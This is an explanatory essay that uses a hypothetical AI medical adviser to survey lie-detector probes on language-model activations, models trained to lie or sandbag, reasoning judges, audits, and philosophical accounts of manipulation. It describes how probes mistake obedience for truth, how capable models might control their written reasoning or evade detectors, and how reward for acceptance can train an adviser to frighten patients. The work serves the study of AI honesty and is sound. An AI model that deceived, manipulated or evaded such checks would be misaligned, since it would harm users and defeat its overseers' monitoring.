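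A developer could avoid the result by finding an evaluator that is right in every possible situation, but Mara needs advice because no such evaluator exists. A more promising approach is to stop being indifferent between models that score equally well, and to choose between them based on how they work inside. Christiano and colleagues examined several ways of penalising the human simulator during training and found counterexamples to each, but their standard was demanding, since a method had to work in the worst case they could think of. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback with tools that interpret a model's internal states. Developers could also accept good evidence that a model is honest instead of requiring certainty.

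Relaxing the other assumptions does not avoid the problem in the same way. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions have one clear meaning, and that the evaluator reasons from an accurate picture of the world. A real adviser might have no concept that matches what Mara means by "benefit", and then it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer.

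### How to build a lie detector

A standard way to reward a human expert for honesty is to pay them by the Brier score, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. An expert who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not. An expert who really puts Mara's chance at 30% expects 79 cents from saying so and only 70 cents from announcing 60%. But a language model cannot receive the money, and we have no reason to think it would care about it. Asking the model about its beliefs is not much better, because the same training shaped its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model.

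A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then transforms these lists in a series of layers before predicting the next token. Researchers call these numbers the model's activations. A probe is a small, separate program that reads them.

To build one, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last word, since by then the model has processed the whole statement. Then they fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone. The simplest common choice computes

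p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the researchers adjust until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Finally, they test the probe on statements that it has not seen, preferably about other subjects. If it works, it could flag an adviser that says "the operation would help" while its activations look the way they do for false statements.

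Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an early probe of this kind for Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probe classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly on subjects it had not been trained on, depending on the subject and the layer. On scientific facts, it was 81% to 83% accurate. They then negated some of these facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A second probe, trained on data that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, was only 53% to 60% accurate on the negated facts.

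### Whether the probe tracks belief

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had probably found a feature that matched truth in the training statements but stopped matching it when the sentences changed slightly, rather than a representation of truth itself. Training on more negated sentences would probably fix this failure, but they thought the difficulty was general, because a classifier will use any feature that separates its training examples. The true statements in a training set might also be more familiar or more widely accepted than the false ones. Since people supply the labels, a probe could even learn to detect what people would judge to be true, which is the same mistake the human simulator makes.

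Some critics argue that a language model has no beliefs to detect because it only predicts the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet we keep track of the truth in many matters because doing so helps us reproduce. Keeping track of the truth could also help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly answer the claims that models are "merely stochastic parrots" or depend only on memorisation and shallow shortcuts. These replies show that models could have something like beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does.

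Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: it is usually right about things the model should know;
- coherence: it fits together logically, so that it does not mark a statement and its negation as both true;
- uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects;
- use: the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

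The early probe failed on coherence. Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, argues that we need some standard of rationality to attribute beliefs, because any behaviour is consistent with sufficiently bizarre beliefs. If an internal state reliably tracked Mara's chance of benefiting and guided her adviser's other outputs, she could compare it with what the adviser told her without settling whether the adviser has beliefs in the full human sense.

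### Probes that mistake obedience for truth

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested what probes track by instructing three language models to play 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The dataset contains 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. To establish what a model "believed", the researchers asked it each question five times as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, and kept only questions it answered correctly.

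Von Klinski and colleagues count any departure from the assistant's usual answer as a lie, because a false answer can harm users whatever the reason for it. An actor playing a flat-earther is not lying in the usual sense, so a probe that accepted the character's answers as honest would not obviously be wrong. But they wanted to know whether a probe can recover what the model would otherwise say, which is the right question for Mara.

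Von Klinski and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranks a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes they tested scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer in that test came with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the same instruction, several probes scored much lower. One that reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

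They suspected that some probes were detecting obedience. To test this, they asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful. The exception had already ranked answers the wrong way round in the first test. This is a serious problem for Mara, because if a clinic instructed its adviser to recommend the operation to everybody, a false recommendation would be obedient, and probes like these might rate it as honest.

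The same experiment partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the model had instructions to answer wrongly, so that obedience no longer went along with truth. The probe scored 0.98 in the test where true and false answers shared an instruction, and at least 0.90 on all three models in both persona tests. So researchers can remove a misleading correlation once they know about it, but they can't be sure they have found them all. On another of the models, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly but still scored only 0.17 when the answers shared an instruction, so something that nobody has identified must have misled it.

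### Testing detectors on models trained to lie

A dishonest adviser might have learned to lie in training rather than been instructed to, which would make it much harder to know when it is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may just produce the words by reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

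Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some "know" that the user is a woman, for instance, but deny it when asked. To make sure that the models were lying, the researchers discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They then checked whether the belief affected behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that takes the user to be a woman should translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French using the feminine *contente*, not *content*. Models trained to hide the user's gender behaved as intended in 60% of such cases on average when built from the open model Qwen 3.5 27B, and in 78% when built from its successor, Qwen 3.6 27B. Models trained to do badly at maths on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

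For comparison, they told ordinary models to lie about trivia, using only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral instruction. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
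| Probe that reads activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Probe that reads activations when the model replies to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier based on the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

The "Did you lie?" probe did best of the three detectors on trained liars. It scored 85% on models that were instructed, but not trained, to hide the user's gender, so the training itself seems to have caused its lower score on trained liars. The other two detectors did badly even on the instructed models. Across 31 models told to lie about trivia, detection worked better on more capable models, but nobody has shown that this holds for trained liars.

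Even the earlier successes were partly due to measurement errors. A 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe in the first row caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the study's released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of lies.

Suppose a detector catches 65% of lies and wrongly flags 35% of honest answers, and Mara thinks her adviser's recommendation has a 10% chance of being a lie. If the detector flags the recommendation, that chance rises to only 17%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to just under 6%. With a detector that catches 85% of lies and wrongly flags 15% of honest answers, the chances would be 39% and 2%.

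The weaker detector is more useful to somebody with many cases. Out of 10,000 honest recommendations, it would flag about 3,500. If a tenth of the recommendations were lies, it would flag about 3,800, a difference far too large to be chance. An auditor who knew the false alarm rate to within a percentage point or two could therefore tell that something was wrong, though not which patients had heard the lies. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditors, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They think the weak hope is plausible and the strong one far out of reach.

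Their experiment may also overstate how well the detectors work. To show that a test model is lying, researchers have to detect its hidden belief by some other means, so the tests include only lies that could already be detected. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors either, though a developer might do so by accident if it rewarded a model for passing their checks.

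Lie detectors can also miss statements that are true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some of them reliably deceive without saying anything false. If Mara's adviser told her only that nearly all patients go home within three days, a probe for false statements should not flag this, because the adviser would internally represent the statement as true.

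Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which provides another source of evidence that is much easier to read. Cooney and colleagues gave this reasoning to a second AI model, the judge, which had no access to the instructions or training that caused the lies. The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on the trained liars, much higher than the probes, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for lies that showed up in the reasoning. A written plan to deceive Mara would be strong evidence against her adviser. Finding no such plan would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Cooney and colleagues also warn that more capable models may become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

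### Who can run these checks

Mara can't run any of these checks on an adviser she reaches through a website or a clinic's app. She sees its answers and perhaps some of its reasoning, but a probe needs the model's activations. The developer has these, as does anyone who runs a fully published model. Outside auditors have whatever access the developer gives them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a case study on lie detection, in which the probe's inputs depend on the auditor's level of access. The test data come from models instructed to deceive, and Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that a probe that works on such data may not work on a model that learned to lie in training.

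Mara therefore has to decide whether to trust the developer or the auditor, which is the novice/expert problem again. The developer has an obvious interest in a favourable result, and an auditor that depends on the developer for fees or access may share it. Mara can ask who paid for the audit, whether the auditors could examine the model's activations, and whether they were free to publish an unfavourable result. She can understand the answers without knowing how a probe works.

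An auditor can also build a track record that would be hard for an adviser to match. Somebody could prepare twenty models, train ten of them to lie, and ask the auditor to pick out the liars without saying how many there are. Cooney and colleagues recommend similar contests, in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them. Anybody can check the score afterwards, because the team that built the models knows which ones it trained to lie. The record would still be weak evidence that the auditor can catch kinds of lies that nobody knows how to build.

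A good audit would also have to cover the version of the adviser that Mara uses. Developers update their models, and a clinic can add its own instructions after a model has passed an audit. If the clinic told the adviser to recommend surgery whenever possible, the auditor's report would still be accurate about the original model, but nobody would have checked the adviser Mara was relying on.

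## What makes an influence manipulative

Suppose auditors have good evidence that the exact version of the adviser Mara uses never lies. It could still push her towards the operation by frightening her, wearing her down or leaving out whatever might make her hesitate. Most people would call at least some of this manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common, so some of them count as manipulation what others would call ordinary persuasion.

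The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would answer both at once, but then someone would have to show that an adviser had wronged them before they could call the adviser's influence manipulative. Most philosophers therefore look for a definition that people could apply before they agree about the ethics.

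### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits an adviser that has learned which sentence works best on anxious patients, because Mara reads the sentence without knowing why the adviser chose it. The definition also clearly separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, because Mara knows when somebody is giving her a reason or threatening her.

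But a lot of manipulation is done openly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects several examples from other philosophers. In one, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. In another, an employee openly encourages a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink. They both want the same promotion, and the colleague relapses and loses the job. Both women could be fully aware of what is going on.

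Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, even if they don't hide the influence. That is true of a salesman who pretends to give neutral advice, but not of a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since they know what he wants.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the target's reaction. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the salesman hasn't manipulated him under this definition, even though he did just what he would have done to a more gullible customer. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to the victims, and that governments would teach the public to spot manipulation instead of restraining the manipulators. This objection seems weaker than the counterexamples, because "manipulate" may work like "persuade", which also requires success, and we can still blame the salesman for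 trying.

### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it goes to something that matters little for the choice. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example, because he gives Othello unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions as well as false beliefs. Anne Barnhill's similar definition adds that the result is typically against the target's own interest, or probably is in the present case.

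Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what counts as a fault. Noggle's early account and one by Claudia Mills go by what the manipulator regards as faulty, while Jason Hanna goes by what is in fact faulty. Suppose Mara's adviser sincerely overestimates a danger and makes her far too afraid of it. The adviser might be manipulating her on Hanna's version, but it has only made a mistake on Noggle's.

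Nagging and emotional blackmail are the usual counterexamples, because they can work on someone whose beliefs and feelings are appropriate. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described such a case in 1986. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so the doctor does not coerce him. Faden and her colleagues classify this sort of pressure, which lies between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

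Pressure can't account for all manipulation either. If the adviser lies to Mara about her chances, she may feel no pressure. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that it is one way to manipulate people. Joel Rudinow had already combined the two ideas in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more of the examples, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two different things.

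### Interference with reasons

Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo both explain what manipulative influences have in common by how they relate to reasons. Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. They want her either to fail to do what she has reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason.

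This covers lying, nagging and manipulation towards a good end. If the operation is right for Mara but the adviser gets her to accept it only because she wants to please her surgeon, she does the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo also does not have to claim that manipulation bypasses thought. Iago's plan works only because Othello draws conclusions from the evidence.

Gorin and Renzo count an influence as manipulative only if it involves a deliberate failure or interference. A cruder version of the idea would count any non-rational influence, including graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. It would also count dressing up for a job interview, since that tells the employer very little about how the candidate behaves on an ordinary day.

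They have difficulty saying which reasons count. Suppose the adviser hides a badly flawed study from Mara because it expects her to take the study seriously. It has helped her respond to the medical facts but stopped her from responding to some of the available evidence. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether her reasons come from the facts or the evidence. Philosophers also distinguish several other kinds of reason.

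On Noggle's more recent Mistake Account (2025), manipulators influence people by inducing mistakes. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Pressure induces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. If Mara still thinks she should refuse but accepts in order to stop the adviser's reminders, she makes this second kind of mistake. The account unites trickery and pressure better than Rudinow's "or" does, but it is doubtful whether pressure always works through akrasia. A parent might sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth buying a phone for, and so give in without acting against their better judgement.

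### Careless influence and cluster concepts

Klenk puts the common feature in the manipulator's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively, in his view, if they meet two conditions:

- they use some method to get another person to do, think or feel something;
- they do not care whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for it.

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Klenk compares the manipulator to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. To apply Klenk's definition, we can ask whether someone would have chosen the same method of influence even if it revealed no reasons. One of his examples is a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show people a reason to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers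 would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app.

The definition covers the father's guilt trip because it doesn't require anything to be hidden. Its weakness is that it covers so much else. Klenk accepts that a great deal of selling counts as manipulation, as does much of what parents do with small children, and even coercion may count. He replies that manipulation is not bad by definition. This reply is consistent, but it means that Mara learns less from finding out that her adviser manipulated her.

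Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. He treats it as a cluster concept, so whether an influence is manipulative depends on how closely it resembles the clearest examples. In those examples, one person operates another as if she were a machine, which he calls "mechanification". The resemblance grows with the number and strength of certain features, such as getting into someone's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, acting without transparency and having effects that she does not want. Cohen can cover both nagging and lying without a single definition that fits both, but he cannot give a firm verdict on borderline cases. In the same collection, Barnhill suggests that we often don't need a firm verdict. When somebody calls an influence manipulative, we can ask which feature of it worries them and whether that feature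 is a problem.

### Four things the adviser might do

The accounts come apart when we apply them to Mara. Suppose the adviser does one of the following, and she accepts an operation that she would otherwise have refused:

- **Omission.** It leaves out a trial in which patients of her age gained nothing, because the result would discourage her.
- **Fear.** Mara has said that she dreads losing her independence. The adviser dwells on this in every conversation, although it thinks the risk is small.
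- **Repetition.** It sends her the same recommendation every morning, with nothing new in it, until she gives in.
- **A sound argument.** It gives her a sound argument that she understands, but only because it predicts that the argument will work. It would have used a bad one if that had worked better.

For now, assume that the adviser has intentions in the same way as a person.

| Account | Omission | Fear | Repetition | Sound argument |
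|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Only if she does not notice | No | Probably not, since she can see the argument |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996, Barnhill) | Yes, if it leaves her with a false belief | Yes, if her fear outgrows the risk | No | No |
| Pressure (Faden and colleagues) | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Interference with reasons (Gorin, Renzo) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for Gorin, no for Renzo |
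| Induced mistakes (Noggle 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she gives in against her own judgement | No |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster concept (Cohen) | Close resemblance | Close resemblance | Weaker, because it is open | Weakest |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. For instance, Barnhill might not count the adviser's use of fear as manipulation if the operation was in Mara's interest. But the omission is manipulative on nearly every account. It is also the clearest case of dishonesty in the list, because the adviser means to leave her with a false belief. By contrast, the adviser could repeat itself every morning and still be completely honest.

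The sound argument causes the most disagreement. Mara has weighed a good reason and acted on it, so it is hard to see what is wrong with her decision. If the adviser knows that the argument is sound, its influence even meets the usual definition of rational persuasion. Klenk's verdict seems mistaken if Mara is asking whether this decision rests on a distortion. It makes more sense if she is asking whether to keep relying on the adviser, because an adviser that picks arguments only for their effect will use a bad one as soon as that works better. She can't tell from the argument itself how the adviser picked it, because a sincere adviser might have given her the same argument in the same words.

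### Manipulation without intentions

An AI adviser may not have intentions, and a system's intentions are at least as hard to establish as its beliefs. Suppose a developer rewards the adviser whenever a patient accepts its recommendation. In training, 400 out of 1,000 patients accept after a plain explanation, and 550 out of 1,000 after one that dwells on how their health could decline. Training therefore makes the frightening explanation more common, although nobody told the system to frighten patients and perhaps nobody noticed that it does.

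Even humans can manipulate others without realizing it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them, although she has no conscious intention to. Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator aims to get the other person to do something and is reckless about how. But Manne and Baron still assume that the manipulator has a mind with aims, and it is controversial whether an AI system has one.

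Jessica Pepp and colleagues, in their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, try to do without that assumption. One way is to define manipulation by the influence alone. Barnhill's definition, for example, describes what happens to the target and does not mention the manipulator's state of mind. On its own, such a definition is too broad. In an example from Pepp and colleagues, Jane is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it does not manipulate her.

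They therefore add the condition that a behaviour or feature is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the relevant influence on people like the target. The mud does not meet this condition, because its tendency to frighten people is no part of why it looks like a crack. Joan's gifts meet it. The advertisements that Facebook's algorithm selects also meet it, because the algorithm places them according to how likely a user is to respond.

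Mara's adviser also meets this condition if it uses the frightening explanation because that explanation got more acceptances in training, but not if it mentions decline only because medical textbooks do. A developer could investigate which is the case by training a second version without the reward for acceptance and comparing how often the two mention decline. But the condition can't be sufficient for manipulation, since a surgeon who keeps using a clear explanation because it helps patients decide also meets it. We still need to explain what makes the influence faulty.

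Pepp and colleagues leave open whether "manipulation" already covers influence without intentions. They consider treating talk of manipulative machines as loose but useful, like saying that a thermometer tells us the temperature. They find it most promising to ask which concept would serve us best. A concept that does not require intentions would pick out systems whose harmful influence is systematic, and regulators could apply it without making unreliable judgements about inner states.

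In a later chapter of the collection, Sven Nyholm stays closer to the ordinary idea that manipulativeness is a vice. Only a moral agent can have a vice and be responsible for it, and he thinks that no current technology is one. But a machine can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way, just as a robot can have an emotional facial expression without feeling the emotion. A machine can also belong to a team of humans and machines that manipulates people. On this view, if a clinic deploys Mara's adviser, watches its acceptance rates and decides to keep using it, the clinic and the adviser together manipulate her.

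That works less well if nobody at the clinic or the developer knows about the frightening explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that we could also call an algorithm manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent it from manipulating people. A developer that rewards acceptance and never checks how the system obtains it would probably fail this test. Mara would then at least know whom to blame. But if the designers had taken every reasonable precaution and the adviser still frightened her, the test would not count this as manipulation, even though the effect on her would be the same.

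Klenk suggests that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating us. He wrote in 2021 that most AI systems cannot comprehend causality, so they can hardly aim to reveal reasons to people. That premise is much harder to defend for current language models, which can explain why a trial result counts for or against an operation. But a fluent explanation does not establish whether a model chose its words because they reveal reasons.

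In his chapter for the collection, Klenk asks instead when a person's behaviour is manipulated, whether or not anybody acted manipulatively. He answers that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. If Mara has a right to hear about the trial, and she accepts because the adviser left it out, her acceptance is manipulated even if the adviser has no mind. We would first have to know what she has a right to, so this account again makes the definition of manipulation depend on ethics.

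### Tarsney's proposal for AI

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also defines manipulation by its effects. He wants a definition that regulators and developers could use without attributing mental states to a system. He also wants it to cover true statements, because a capable system could mislead people badly without saying anything false.

In his view, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Those conditions are that:

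- she has had access to all the available information relevant to the choice;
- she has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

"Available information" means information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet. The conditions are semi-ideal because they do not assume that the person understands everything, draws the right conclusions, reasons well or has unlimited time. Tarsney chose conditions that researchers could at least approximate with real people, so that nobody has to decide what a perfectly rational person would want.

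"Endorse" means endorse for Mara's actual circumstances. A fully informed Mara would have no reason to gather more information herself, but she might well advise the real Mara to do so before deciding. When Mara would have refused without the adviser's statement, the statement is manipulative if it tends to make her accept and she would, under semi-ideal conditions, regard accepting as worse than refusing.

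Tarsney defines deception similarly, as moving someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. An influence can meet one definition without meeting the other. In each row of the table, Mara starts at 30% and needs 50%, as before.

| Her estimate after the statement | Her estimate under semi-ideal conditions | Deceptive? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | No | No |
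| 95% | 60% | Yes, because it overshoots by 35 points when she started only 30 points away | No, because she would endorse accepting |
| 55% | 45% | No, because she ends up 10 points away instead of 15 | Yes, because she would endorse refusing |
| 60% | 30% | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the statement makes Mara's estimate more accurate but her decision worse. This can happen whenever a decision depends on a threshold, so an auditor who measured only the accuracy of patients' beliefs could miss the worse decision.

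Tarsney thinks AI systems should meet a stricter standard than people do. People tolerate a lot of mild deception from one another. For example, a lawyer might say she is confident that the jury will acquit her client, or a car maker might advertise its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. People have learned to expect this and discount it. They are also roughly equal in intelligence and communication skill, which limits how much they can gain from such deception.

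AI systems can write personalised messages to millions of people at once, and they may become far better at persuasion than any human. People may also come to trust them so completely that they stop checking. Tarsney says he relies on his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards. Competing persuaders may not cancel each other out, because one political party might get access to a better system a few months before its rival. Tarsney also cites an earlier argument by Evans and colleagues that a strict standard would be easier to enforce on machines, partly because it costs less to monitor them, and that protecting an AI system's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's.

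Evans and colleagues hoped that truthful AI systems could also protect people from subtler deception. For example, Mara could ask her adviser, "Would I significantly change my mind if I researched this independently for a day?" Tarsney thinks such questions are useful but not enough. Mara might not think to ask, and a capable system might discourage her from asking or find a misleading answer that is not plainly false.

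His definition treats the adviser's four acts alike, however they influence Mara. If she would endorse the operation under semi-ideal conditions, none of them is manipulative, because each leads her to a choice she would endorse. If she would endorse refusing, all four are manipulative. Even the sound argument is manipulative if it leads her to accept but leaves out something that would have persuaded her to refuse.

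Tarsney intends his definition of manipulation to depend on whether an AI system leads people to beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. He does not require the influence to be covert, because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still respond to it. But his definition implies that the adviser does not manipulate Mara when it terrifies her into an operation she would have endorsed anyway, which is hard to accept. Tarsney relies on what she would endorse rather than on an objective standard because he does not want AI systems to be paternalistic. His definition rules out replacing her values with the developer's, but it still allows the adviser to use fear to get her to act on her own values.

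The definition can also cover innocent mistakes. If the adviser relies in good faith on a flawed study, and publicly available information would have shown Mara the flaw, its recommendation may be manipulative. This is less odd as a standard for a product than as a description of a person, since a car can be unsafe even if nobody meant it to be.

A more practical problem is that nobody knows what Mara would endorse after seeing all the research. Because she has no medical training, she might still misjudge the operation after months of reading, and the order in which she read the studies might affect her conclusion. Her scans are also not available to humanity as a whole, so for medical advice the definition needs to include the patient's private records. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by studying groups, recording what patients choose without advice, what they choose after hearing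 from the adviser, and what they endorse after long and well-informed deliberation. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work.

### Why manipulation is wrong when it is

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, most of us would be glad. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it, though Cohen denies that it is even typically bad. He thinks it often just smooths over social awkwardness, as when somebody uses a little charm to put a nervous guest at ease.

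Harm is the most obvious explanation of what is wrong with manipulation, though an incomplete one. An adviser that frightens Mara into a useless operation does her serious harm, which makes the manipulation worse. But even if the operation cures her, many people would think the adviser should not have frightened her into it.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a subtler argument from welfare. Manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about what matters. This can apply to Mara even though her adviser knows far more about the operation than she does. Her decision also depends on how much she would mind a failed operation, which she probably knows better than the adviser.

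Many philosophers say instead that manipulation undermines autonomy. Whether it does depends on what makes a choice a person's own. A related explanation, going back to Kant, is that manipulators treat people as things. Mills says a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. This describes the adviser with the sound argument well. But the explanation may condemn too much, because on a narrow view of reason any appeal to emotion would treat someone as a thing.

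Renzo's version avoids this. He thinks manipulators use a person's capacity to respond to reasons as a means to their own ends. He applies this to benevolent manipulation too. If the adviser frightens Mara for the sake of her health, it still imposes that end on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. But a system without aims or attitudes may not be able to treat anybody as a means. If it can't, the disrespect has to come from the people who built or deployed the adviser, and there may be none if they took proper care.

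Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, observes that most philosophers try to explain why manipulation is wrong in non-moral terms, without mentioning any other wrong. Her "Reductive View" is that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. A summary on the German social science site Soziopolis adds that these are rights against interference by other people. People sometimes call them autonomy rights, but Gibert does not think they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

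Her view explains some of Mara's complaints better than others. It easily explains the complaint about the omitted trial, because a patient has a strong claim to information that bears on her consent. If Mara has asked the adviser to stop, its daily messages might infringe a right to be left alone. It is harder to name a right that the adviser infringes by dwelling on a real but small danger. The sound argument probably infringes no right, which would explain why it seems much less objectionable than the others, even to somebody who agrees with Klenk that it is manipulative.

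The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gibert has to find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation. She also needs independent reasons to believe in those rights, or she could invent a new right whenever a case didn't fit her account.

*Manipulation in Work and Play* challenges Gibert's evidence. Gibert relies on cases of seemingly permissible manipulation in legal advocacy, negotiation and games, but the ethics of manipulative tactics in these areas is very much in dispute. The paper also argues that the more important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. If it is, whoever deploys Mara's adviser needs a justification for frightening her, and Mara does not have to identify a particular right first.

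Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship, and those terms vary. Poker players expect their opponents to mislead them, while Mara consulted an adviser because she wanted help with a decision she could not evaluate alone. So even if bluffing is permissible in poker, that may show little about medical advice.

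## When an influenced choice is still a person's own

If the adviser frightens Mara into having the operation, most people would agree that it has treated her badly, but the decision may still be her own. Theories of autonomy differ over whether that depends on her motives, how she came to have them, her ability to respond to reasons or her relations with other people.

Many of the standard examples in this literature are addicts, victims of brainwashing and people raised under oppression. The theories therefore deal better with strange desires than with false beliefs. This matters for Mara, because an adviser will mostly change what she believes about the operation.

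### Endorsing one's motives

An addict may want a drug and also want to be free of that desire. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt called desires about one's own desires "second-order". He argued that people act of their own free will when they act on the desire they want to act on, but that an addict who takes the drug while wishing he would act on a different desire does not take it of his own free will. Philosophers often apply the same idea to autonomy.

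Suppose Mara accepts the operation because she hopes to walk without pain, and she is glad to be moved by that hope rather than by her fear of hospitals. On Frankfurt's account, the choice is her own. It would not be her own if she signed the form because she was embarrassed to keep the surgeon waiting, and despised herself for it.

Second-order desires can conflict too, so Frankfurt had to say more about what endorsement is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes his revisions. He first required that nothing at the higher level opposes the endorsement and that the person thinks further deliberation would not change it. But an addict who has drearily given up the struggle could meet both conditions, so Frankfurt then required the endorsement to be active and wholehearted.

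A choice based on a lie can easily pass this test. If the adviser tells Mara 60% when it believes 30%, she may accept the operation wholeheartedly, because the lie has not changed her desires about her desires.

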